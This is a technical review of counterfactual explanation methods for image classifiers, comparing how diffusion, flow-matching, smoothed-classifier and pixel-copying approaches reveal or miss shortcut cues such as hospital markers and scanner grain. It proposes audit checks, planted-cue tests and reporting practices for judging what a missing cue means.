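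For a standard ImageNet classifier, the filter improved the FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%, so some of the discarded gradient had helped change decisions. Much of it was probably adversarial, but the filter could also remove the gradient for a shortcut. If a diffusion model associated "pneumonia" with cloudy lungs but not with a hospital's marker, the filter would remove the marker's gradient. The filter might keep that gradient if the diffusion model had been trained on the same biased X-rays as the classifier. Farid and colleagues did not test either case.

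The method worked well for large, visible cues. When the classifier mislabelled young bald eagles, the counterfactuals gave them the white heads of adult birds. Farid and colleagues then collected 50 photographs of young eagles from the internet, and the classifier mislabelled 88% of them. They warn that general-purpose diffusion models may work less well on specialised images such as biomedical ones, where many of the shortcuts in this literature occur.

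### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity, the direction and speed of the change to make to an image or its code. Following these velocities in small steps transforms one collection of images into another. The cues such a method can show depend heavily on whether it changes codes or pixels.

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) moves the latent codes of an existing generator, either a variational autoencoder (VAE) or StyleGAN3. One pass through a flow model removes information about the current class, and a second adds information about the target class. The method needs only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients, so it could also explain the judgements of human annotators.

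LeapFactual first encodes the photograph and takes the classifier's first decision from the reconstruction, so any marker the generator erases is gone before the flow starts. The experiments could hardly have revealed this loss. On faces, the method reached the target class 99% of the time after 20 steps, but StyleGAN3 had generated all the starting images, so they were in its range by construction. On handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues compared the counterfactuals with the reconstructions instead of the originals, so details lost in reconstruction did not count against the method.

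In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss by changing pixels directly. They pair each image x₀ from one class with a similar image x₁ from another, and train the network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. They use a VAE to choose the pairs but not to generate the images. On CIFAR-10, CounterFlow reached the target class every time, compared with 16% of the time for FastDiME, a fast diffusion method. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, though, too small to contain much of the fine texture at issue here.

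CounterFlow also has the opposite weakness, in that it may change features the classifier ignores. Its training pairs show how two classes differ in the data, and the classifier affects training only by sorting the images and through a small additional loss. The published sequences give some reason for concern, because in most of them the decision flips early and the image keeps changing long afterwards. Sevellec and colleagues say these later steps make the result more plausible. A viewer who sees only the first and last images can't tell which changes affected the decision.

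### Following a smoothed copy of the classifier

Other methods change the gradient instead of the generator. DVCE, a 2022 diffusion method, combines the classifier's gradient with that of a second network trained to resist adversarial examples. Farid and colleagues found that the second network influenced the counterfactuals, so the images did not explain the first classifier alone.

A classifier's score can rise and fall abruptly between similar images, even realistic ones, so a search for a counterfactual may get stuck or exploit a small irregularity. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) address this with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which trains a smoothed copy of the classifier.

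1. Train a copy to give the same outputs as the original classifier. The training images include blends of two photographs and images altered by an adversary, and the copy has smoother internal functions.
2. Pass the copy's gradient through a pixel-space diffusion model and change the image slightly.
3. Block changes that an earlier counterfactual already used, and restore the original pixels in regions that do not need to change.
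4. Repeat until the original classifier changes its decision.

The third step can reveal several cues. For a smile classifier, one counterfactual covered the smile with heavy makeup, and another outlined the face in black without touching the mouth. A GAN search could use a similar rule, but only for cues its generator can vary.

Smoothing helps the search. On simple images of squares, SCE flipped every decision with the smoothed copy but only 2% without it. On real faces, however, SCE flipped 81% of the smile classifier's decisions, while three other diffusion methods flipped at least 99%.

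SCE-LITE-HQ combines the same idea with ready-made latent diffusion models, which avoids training a generator for each dataset. Zeid and Bender used Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM for tissue slides. Their method took 0.66 seconds per image, against 32 for SCE, and worked at 1024 by 1024 pixels. At that size, the counterfactuals for a hair-colour classifier changed blue eyes as well as blond hair. FastDiME left the eyes unchanged, which Zeid and Bender attribute to its lower resolution. Higher resolution can evidently help with small features, though Stable Diffusion may also have learned to draw blue eyes and blond hair together.

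Zeid and Bender write that the smoothed copy bypasses the original classifier's "high-frequency noise". Some of that noise may be a response to the faint but informative patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, and training the copy on an adversary's small changes makes it ignore such patterns. The copy may therefore ignore scanner grain that the original relies on, and the search would then leave the grain unchanged even if the generator could draw it perfectly. In the running example, a smoothed gradient of (1, 1, 0) produces the same explanation as a frozen marker.

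This is an inference from how they train the copy, and their comparisons do not isolate a reliance on fine noise. The usual score for these methods would not reveal the problem either. Zeid and Bender measure the share of decisions flipped in the original classifier that also flip in a smoothed copy. That share was 44% when the search followed the original's gradient and 87% when it followed the copy's. But a counterfactual that correctly changed only the grain would fail this test, because the smoothed copy would not respond to the change.

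Bender and colleagues use a better check for flaws peculiar to one network. They train another copy from a different random start and see whether its decision flips too. The second copy probably won't share an accidental flaw, but it may well learn a faint pattern that occurs in real images. Whether it learns that pattern depends on how much the copying smooths the classifier.

### Changing or borrowing real pixels

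A search can do without a generator by changing the pixels directly, as Boreiko and colleagues did when they found the Granny Smith watermark. They look for the image x that gives the target class k the highest probability within a fixed distance of the photograph x₀:

$$\max_x \; \log p_f(k \mid x) \quad \text{with} \quad \|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The distance adds up the pixel changes after raising them to the power p, and then takes the p-th root. The choice of p affects which cues appear. For a small step, and ignoring the limits on pixel brightness, the best change to pixel i is proportional to

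$$|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

where gᵢ is the gradient at that pixel. With p = 2, a pixel with a tenth of the gradient changes a tenth as much. With p = 1.5, it changes a hundredth as much. Lower values of p thus favour compact marks over weak patterns that cover the whole image.

Boreiko and colleagues chose 1.5 because a value of 2 often altered the background, while a value of 1 gave single pixels extreme colours. Eighteen machine learning researchers rated 38% of the images made with 1.5 as realistic, compared with 34% for 2 and 24% for 1. These ratings don't show that 1.5 is the best setting for finding grain.

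The bigger restriction is that the search requires a classifier that resists adversarial examples. Such a classifier may not use the fine cues that an ordinary one does, so the search could miss them.

Real images can supply the changes instead. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues proposed explaining a decision by copying regions from an image of another class. A patch copied directly from a photograph contains its watermark, stitches or grain exactly as the camera recorded them, so the explanation can use even a mark that appears in only one reference image. But if the patch includes both cloudy lung and a marker, the change in the classifier's decision doesn't show which one mattered. The edges of the patch could also affect the classifier.

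*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a more selective method that transfers pixel values and can make a healthy scan look diseased to the classifier.

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Find a small set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the "diseased" decision when everything else is masked.
3. List the different brightness values in that set.
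4. Place a rectangle on the healthy scan and move the pixels inside it gradually towards the listed values.
5. If the decision doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

The method changed 85% of decisions on brain scans and 67% on skin photographs while staying within a limited distance of the original image. A GAN and a diffusion model succeeded more often on the skin photographs, but they altered the images much more.

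Copying values in this way loses their arrangement. A letter L and a plain white square can contain the same brightness values, so the method could brighten a corner without drawing the letter. It may reveal a cue based on brightness but miss one based on shape or texture. A simpler version in the same study pastes the selected pixels with their arrangement intact, but this often replaces a large part of the picture, including entire skin lesions. Both versions depend on the reference images, so they cannot add a cue that none of those images contains.

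### Should an explanation be realistic?

These methods reflect a disagreement about what a counterfactual is for. Many researchers, including Bordt and colleagues, want it to be a plausible image. This helps exclude adversarial examples, and a doctor can't do much with an image that no patient could produce.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, argue for "Faithful first, Plausible second". They define the two properties for a counterfactual x′ and target class y⁺:

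$$\text{plausible: } x' \sim p(x \mid y^+) \qquad\qquad \text{faithful: } x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$$

Real images in a class follow one distribution. A second distribution describes what the classifier, with its learned weights θ, treats as typical of the class. Sampling from the second starts with random pixels and repeatedly changes them to raise the classifier's score for the class, adding a little noise each time. A counterfactual is faithful if it resembles these samples, even if it looks strange to a person.

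In one example, three methods alter a handwritten 9 until the classifier labels it a 7. One result looks almost unchanged, one looks like an adversarial example, and the third, which uses a generator, looks more like a 7. The classifier is highly confident in all three, so its score can't show which image best explains the classifier. The third image's realism may come from the generator.

Altmeyer and colleagues' method, ECCCo, searches for images that are typical under the classifier and that it classifies with high certainty. Restricting the search to the main directions of variation made the method less faithful for a simple digit classifier. They suggest that vulnerable classifiers may be especially sensitive to the variation that the restriction leaves out. A generator with a limited range could reduce faithfulness in the same way.

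The measured differences on images are small. For the simple classifier, the average distance from the classifier's own samples was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.246 for the restricted version and 0.248 for the method with a generator. For a better digit classifier, all three scored 0.248. In a test on housing data, the method with a generator did about as well as ECCCo when the classifier had learned to model the data realistically. So plausible explanations can also be faithful, but only if the classifier has learned something plausible.

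*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* raises the concern that a counterfactual may reflect the generator's own biases, which is also a reason not to rely on realism. On both brain scans and skin photographs, the GAN's counterfactuals resembled one another much more than the original images did. The study takes this as evidence that the GAN had learned a single simple transformation. This is a warning sign, although the GAN used default settings and the classifier may itself have relied on a shortcut.

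Omitting the generator removes this bias, but the value of p, the masks and the choice of reference images still affect what a person sees. These choices are easier to inspect and vary than a generator's weights.

The two sides disagree less about text markers than it seems. Real X-rays contain markers, so an X-ray with its marker removed can be plausible by Altmeyer and colleagues' definition. If a GAN cannot make that change, the range of images it can produce is too limited, and both sides should want a better generator. Bender and colleagues similarly prefer a crude image that correctly reveals a cue to a beautiful one that doesn't.

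A real cue too faint for people to see is a harder case. An auditor still needs to know about it, and a measured change in the classifier's score would be more useful than a picture. Advocates of explanations that are faithful to the classifier also include patterns that it treats as typical but that no real image contains. These patterns may matter for security, but they don't count as cues here.

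Which counterfactuals are useful also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Cao and colleagues offer a variant of LeapFactual that pushes an image past the classifier's boundary, towards a more typical example of the target class. They trained a weak classifier of galaxy shapes on 20% of a collection, and it reached 81.1% accuracy. Adding the more typical images to its training set raised accuracy to 82.4%, while adding ordinary counterfactuals lowered it to 79.7%. The ordinary counterfactuals were worse training data because they reflected the weak classifier's mistakes, which an auditor hopes to find.

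### What each method recovers

The entries for grain are mostly inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | Printed marks and devices | Grain and faint noise | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible networks and flows | Reproduced exactly, but rare ones may barely change | Reproduced exactly, but hardly changed | Poor scaling to large images; ECINN needs an invertible classifier |
| Pixel-space diffusion | Often preserved and changed | Mostly replaced with new grain | A generator trained for each kind of image |
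| Latent diffusion | Only what the autoencoder can draw | Supplied by the decoder | Weaker results on specialised images |
| Flow matching in codes | Only what the underlying generator can draw | Lost or replaced in the reconstruction | Training costs rise with the length of the code |
| Flow matching in pixels | Possible in principle | Unknown | Tests on tiny images only; may change features the classifier ignores |
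| Smoothed copy of the classifier | Depends on the generator | Probably suppressed | An extra network that may not share every cue |
| Pixel search | Can reveal them, as with the watermark | Probably suppressed by robust training | Explains a robust, less accurate classifier |
| Copying whole patches | Preserved exactly | Copied along with the patch | Cannot separate the contents of a patch |
| Copying pixel values | Brightness without shape | Arrangement lost | Depends on the reference images |

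## Testing for missed cues and reading their absence

The comparison above covers methods in general, but the cues a particular explanation misses also depend on the generator, the classifier and the images. An auditor can test that combination with the five checks below. In the first four, the auditor looks for signs that the generator has lost or held constant something the classifier uses. In the fifth, the auditor plants a known cue and counts how often the explanation shows it.

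### The classifier gap, image by image

The cheapest check is to run every test photograph and its reconstruction through the classifier and record the difference in logits.

A generator can miss a cue even when the average gap is small. Suppose one hospital supplies 10% of the X-rays and puts a marker on a fifth of them, so that 2% of all images have one. If the generator erases every marker but reproduces everything else correctly, each affected image has a gap of 4 in the running example, but the average over the test set is only 0.08. An error of 0.1 in every patient's heart size would produce a larger average. The average for that hospital alone is 0.8, which is much harder to overlook.

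Averages by hospital, scanner and patient group are therefore more useful than one overall figure, provided someone recorded those details. If nobody did, the auditor can look at the images with the largest gaps. Averaging absolute values also helps, because positive and negative gaps otherwise cancel.

The explanations can miss a cue even when the gap is zero in every image and subgroup, because frozen and entangled cues leave no gap, and training to reduce the gap can hide an erased cue.

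A large gap means that the reconstruction differs from the photograph in a way that affects the classifier's output, but it does not identify the cue. A gap of 1 could come from a marker that has lost a quarter of its brightness or from a badly drawn heart. If one hospital has unusually large gaps, the cause could be its markers, its scanner's grain, or sicker patients whom the generator draws poorly. A gap may also come from an artifact that the generator added and that no real image contains.

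### Putting the residual back

The residual can help narrow this down. If x′ is the counterfactual and z′ its latent code, adding the residual gives

$$x' + r(x) = x + \big[G(z') - G(E(x))\big]$$

The right-hand side is the original photograph plus the change the search made. This composite therefore keeps the photograph's own marker and grain, and the auditor can see whether the classifier returns to its first decision.

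With the generator that erases markers, the "healthy" counterfactual was just the reconstruction, which scored −1.5. Restoring the residual (0, 0, 1) returns the score to 2.5 and the decision to "disease", so losing the marker, not the search, had flipped the decision. If a composite stays flipped, the visible edit is enough to change the decision on the real photograph, but the classifier may still use the marker as well, since a frozen marker also passes this check.

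For a linear classifier, restoring the whole residual changes the score by exactly the classifier gap, so the auditor learns nothing new. Restoring the residual one region at a time is more useful. If the top-left corner alone brings the decision back, the auditor can search there for the cue. The auditor could also restore only the high frequencies. Both methods narrow the search without identifying the cue, since a corner might contain a marker, a black border and part of a shoulder.

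Composites can also mislead. If the search shrinks the heart, the residual may still contain fine detail along the old outline, and the classifier might respond to that detail. A sensible control is to make the same composite for similar patients without a marker. If the original decision returns just as often for them, the marker is probably not the reason.

### Filtering and counting

Filtering tests the classifier on real images without a generator. The auditor removes a band of frequencies from each image and measures how much the classifier's score changes. This can reveal a dependence on fine detail that a GAN would replace with its own. But the score can also change because filtered images look unlike anything in the training set, as may have happened with the blurred X-rays in the race study. A milder version keeps each image's fine detail but scales it to the strength typical of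 another hospital. The result looks more like a normal X-ray, but the test covers only the strength of the fine detail, not its pattern.

A large effect in the highest frequency band could come from grain, thin wires or the edges of printed letters, so further tests are needed to identify the cue. A small effect doesn't rule out a colour cast or a large white marker, which consist mostly of lower frequencies.

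When researchers can name a mark, they can run a detector for it on the photographs, reconstructions and counterfactuals. If the detector finds markers in 30% of the photographs and 3% of the reconstructions, the generator or the encoder is erasing them. If it finds the same markers in the photograph, the reconstruction and the counterfactual, either the generator is keeping them fixed or the classifier does not use them. Removing the markers from real photographs and scoring those photographs again will usually show which explanation is correct.

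Detector errors can hide a generator's failure to reproduce a rare mark. Suppose 2% of real X-rays show a pacemaker and the generator never produces one. A detector that finds 90% of pacemakers, and wrongly reports a pacemaker in 5% of images without one, will report pacemakers in 6.7% of the real X-rays and 5% of the generated ones. With 1,000 images of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing the detector's results for each real X-ray and its reconstruction, and checking the disagreements by eye, works better than comparing the two totals.

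### Planting a cue

None of these checks measures how often a method shows a cue that the classifier uses. Measuring that requires a classifier whose cue is known.

1. Choose a kind of mark and make it predict the label in a training set.
2. Train a classifier on that set, then add and remove the mark in real images to confirm that the output changes.
3. Explain the classifier's decisions and count how often the mark visibly changes.
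4. Repeat with a classifier trained on images where the mark is unrelated to the label, and count the false alarms.

The red-dot experiment on skin images used a GAN and did the last of these, but it did not do the third. The larger experiments described next all used diffusion models, so their figures are not estimates for GANs.

Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of CelebA photographs so that it correlated with smiling, and trained a smile classifier on them. They compared their method, SCE, with three other diffusion methods. A program with access to the correct answers then stood in for the user, and its judgements of the counterfactuals guided retraining. For example, if a counterfactual strengthens the tag but doesn't change the mouth, the program labels it "not smiling", and adding it to the training set weakens the link between tag and smile.

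| Method | Decisions flipped | Flips that also fooled a second copy of the classifier | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |

The last column counts errors on images in which the tag no longer goes with smiling. An auditor who went by flip rates would prefer DiME to ACE, although DiME's images were nearly useless for repairing the classifier. Most of DiME's flips were probably adversarial, since they did not carry over to the second copy. The results also depended on the type of classifier. With a vision transformer in place of the first network, SCE's images removed only 30.9% of the errors and ACE's 16.0%, while the other two methods' images removed almost none.

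Bender and colleagues' synthetic images of squares come closer to counting how often the explanation shows the cue. The task is to judge the brightness of a small square, but the classifier learned to use the brightness of the background. They divided the rate at which the background changed in the counterfactuals by the rate at which it should have been the dominant feature. The result was 103.9% for SCE (the ratio can exceed 100%), 36.7% for ACE, 7.4% for FastDiME and zero for DiME. When they removed the part of SCE that limits each counterfactual to a few changes, SCE still flipped every decision, but its ratio fell to 25.8%.

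The third planted cue was the look of a hospital's tissue slides: all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. Even SCE's images removed only 22.0% of the errors. Of the three cues, this one most resembles a laboratory or scanner artifact, and it was the hardest for SCE to repair.

Repair is still an indirect measure of what an explanation shows. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, tested a faster diffusion method on the squares. Only 17.5% of its attempts changed the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy, yet one version of the method removed 82.6% of the errors. Retraining can evidently work with a low success rate as long as some examples are good, but a person who looks at five explanations will miss the cue unless it appears in one of them.

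### When the planted cue stays hidden

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made the watermark harder to find. Every face had a watermark, bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the non-smiling ones. They used only 1,000 images for training and validation. The classifier was right on 94.0% of the validation images, which had the same bias, and on 51.3% of balanced test images, where guessing gives 50%. Retraining with SCE's counterfactuals raised accuracy on the balanced images to 79.6%. In another version, the watermark was bold on half of the non-smiling faces and 2% of the smiling ones, and accuracy rose from 59.4% to 86.6%.

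The same procedure failed on one version of the tissue slides. When each hospital's look went almost entirely with one diagnosis, retraining raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. When only one of the two diagnoses was unbalanced in this way, accuracy was 75.4% before and after, and on the worst-served group it fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals and found nothing wrong. Some changed the cells and others the colour, and none looked adversarial. Without a balanced test set, they would have had little reason to suspect a problem. (Bender helped develop SCE and the retraining procedure, so the study is not fully independent.)

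Their work also shows how a score for explanations can mislead. They decided how long to retrain by measuring the share of counterfactuals in which the simulated user agreed that the true class had changed. A generator that could not alter the watermark would do very well on this measure even if the classifier still relied on the watermark, because the generator could flip decisions only by changing the mouth.

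Planted-cue datasets can also contain unplanted cues. When Delzer and Bender grouped heatmaps of the tissue classifier by similarity, images with a black bar across them stood out. The bar appeared in only one class by chance. If an explanation changed the bar, anyone counting only the planted cue would see a false alarm, but the classifier might use the bar.

### Varying how strong the shortcut is

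*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* starts from a suspected cue (a shortcut) and edits only that. For each of several tasks, its researchers trained three classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of positive cases had the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut did not help predict the label. They then used a diffusion model to add or remove the shortcut in test images and measured the average change in predicted probability.

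| Shortcut and label | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, cardiomegaly | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Smile, age | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grew with the bias in every row, which is good evidence that the test responds to the shortcut. But it never reached zero, even for the balanced pacemaker classifier. That classifier's predictions moved by an average of 0.12 in either direction, with increases and decreases nearly cancelling out. The editing probably disturbed other parts of the image. Without the balanced classifier for comparison, an auditor might well take 0.12 as evidence of a shortcut.

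The chest drains show how this kind of test can miss a cue. The most biased classifier's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 when drains were no longer correlated with pneumothorax, so it had almost certainly learned to use them. Adding a drain raised its predicted probability by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, so an auditor who tested only removal would have nearly missed the bias. Removal probably had little effect because the edits often failed to remove the drain. The classifier that guided the edits was trained to recognise drains, and the edits changed its output by only 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers.

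Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use a dictionary of directions in the internal representation of a large pretrained image model, and a diffusion model turns each altered representation into a picture. They count an edit only if it flips the real classifier's decision and measurably changes the intended feature. This check guards against edits that fail or succeed for the wrong reason. With a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, they found that a classifier separating freight cars from passenger cars relied on railway tracks, a previously unreported shortcut. The check can't help with a cue that has no direction in the dictionary, and a model trained on everyday photographs may have none for a scanner's grain.

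### Whether people notice

Users still have to notice the cues that an explanation shows. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested this with pictures of two invented animals built from blocks. The position of the legs defines the species. The researchers also correlated colour and block shape with the species, and left background and posture unrelated to it. They measured what their classifier used by changing one attribute at a time. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour flipped 7.1%, and changing the background flipped 2.6%. The effect of the background had no consistent direction.

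The counterfactuals came from the classifier itself, an invertible network, rather than from a GAN or a diffusion model. A second group of participants saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's output instead of an explanation. Everyone judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Of the 240 people who completed the study, 192 gave usable answers.

| Attribute | Correct with the image grid | Correct with counterfactuals |
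|---|---|---|
| Legs (define the species) | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour (planted) | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape (planted) | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but also led more of them to conclude wrongly that the background mattered, because its colour shifted slightly in the images. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing that shift, 12 decided the background was relevant and 9 dismissed the change as too small to matter. Those nine were right about the background, but the same reasoning would lead a viewer to dismiss a faint but real cue.

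Many participants also expected a relevant attribute to fit every image. They reasoned that colour could not matter if both species came in blue, and most of them missed the colour bias. A shortcut that holds for 80% of the patients could lead a radiologist to make the same mistake.

A real audit is probably harder. These participants had video training and a list of five attributes to consider, including the planted colour. A radiologist would not have a list that included an unknown watermark. However, a radiologist knows what an X-ray should look like, while none of the participants had seen these animals before.

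### What silence is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a classifier uses a hospital marker, and the explanations never show one. How far should that lower the estimate? If p is the chance beforehand, s is the chance that the method shows a marker the classifier uses, and there are no false alarms, then

$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{not shown}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

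Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 classifiers, of which 300 use the marker and 700 don't. A method that shows used markers 90% of the time reveals the marker in 270 of the 300 and misses it in 30. The marker is then absent from the explanations of 730 classifiers, and 30 of those, or 4%, use it. With a method that shows used markers only 10% of the time, the marker is absent from the explanations of 970 classifiers, and 270 of those, or 28%, use it. The auditor sees explanations without the marker in both cases, but learns almost nothing in the second, because 28% is close to the 30% of all the classifiers that use it.

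The probability s must also account for whether the viewer notices the marker. If the marker appears in the explanation 90% of the time, and people notice it as often as Sixt and colleagues' participants found the colour bias, s is 74%. When a viewer doesn't report the marker, the estimate then falls to 10%, rather than the 4% it would reach if viewers always noticed the marker when it appeared.

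False alarms usually affect what can be inferred from a reported marker more than what can be inferred when viewers report none. Suppose viewers wrongly report a marker for 21% of the classifiers that don't use one, the error rate for the background in the same study. With the better method, the absence of a report still lowers the estimated probability that the classifier uses the marker from 30% to 5%, but a report raises it only to 65%, instead of the 100% it would reach without false alarms. With the worse method, the absence of a report raises the estimate from 30% to 33%, because viewers report the marker more often when the classifier doesn't use it than when it does.

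### Why a hundred silent explanations may be no better than one

Producing more explanations from one generator does not reliably make up for a weak method, because the explanations are not independent. If each had an independent 10% chance of showing a used marker, a hundred that showed none would lower the estimated probability that the classifier uses markers from 30% to about 1 in 90,000. But if the generator cannot change markers, all hundred fail for the same reason.

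Suppose there is an even chance that the generator can't change the marker at all. If it can, and the classifier uses the marker, each explanation has a 10% chance of showing it. After a hundred explanations that don't show the marker, the auditor can practically rule out that the generator can change it and the classifier uses it. The classifier may still use the marker if the generator can't change it. That is true of 150 of the original 1,000 classifiers, while 700 don't use the marker, so the estimated chance that the classifier uses it is 150/850, or 18%. More explanations from the same generator would not lower this noticeably. The auditor would learn much more from evidence that the generator can add and remove the marker cleanly, or from explanations produced by a different kind of generator.

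An auditor should estimate s from planted cues that resemble the suspected one. A tag that appears in half of the training images is far easier for a generator to learn than a watermark in 4% of them, so a good result for the tag may not hold for the watermark. Each trial should also use a new pair of mark and classifier, not another image from the same pair. To be 95% confident that a method shows at least 90% of such cues, an auditor would need 29 successes in 29 trials. That is feasible with a generator trained on images alone, because the auditor can reuse it and train new classifiers on subsets of images in which existing marks correlate with the label. It is hardly feasible when each classifier needs its own generator and a week or more of training.

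The calculation matters most for cues that nobody has thought of, because an auditor who can name a cue can test it on real photographs instead. But for unknown cues, s is a guess based on the kinds of cue that people have planted.

### What an audit report should record

Readers cannot judge what a missing cue means without knowing about the generator and the search. An audit report should therefore give:

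- **Training:** the type of generator, its resolution, the number and origin of its training images, how many contained each known mark or device, and whether the classifier took part in training.
- **Search settings:** the inversion method, any truncation, penalties and step limits, and the target score at which the search stopped.
- **Classifier gap:** the average and the largest values in logits, by hospital, scanner and patient group, with examples of the worst reconstructions.
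- **Failures:** how many images the auditor tried to explain, how many never reached the target, and how many someone discarded for poor quality.
- **Planted cues:** which marks the auditor tried, how common and how visible they were, how often they appeared in the explanations, and how often viewers reported one that the classifier did not use.
- **Viewers:** how many there were, what they knew about the images, and whether they had a list of things to look for.
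- **Tests on real images:** which marks the auditor added, removed or filtered, and which suspected cues nobody tested.

The statement "we found no shortcuts" leaves out how well the method detects them. A more useful statement is "the method showed 18 of 20 planted markers, none of the planted scanner effects, and no marker in this classifier's explanations".
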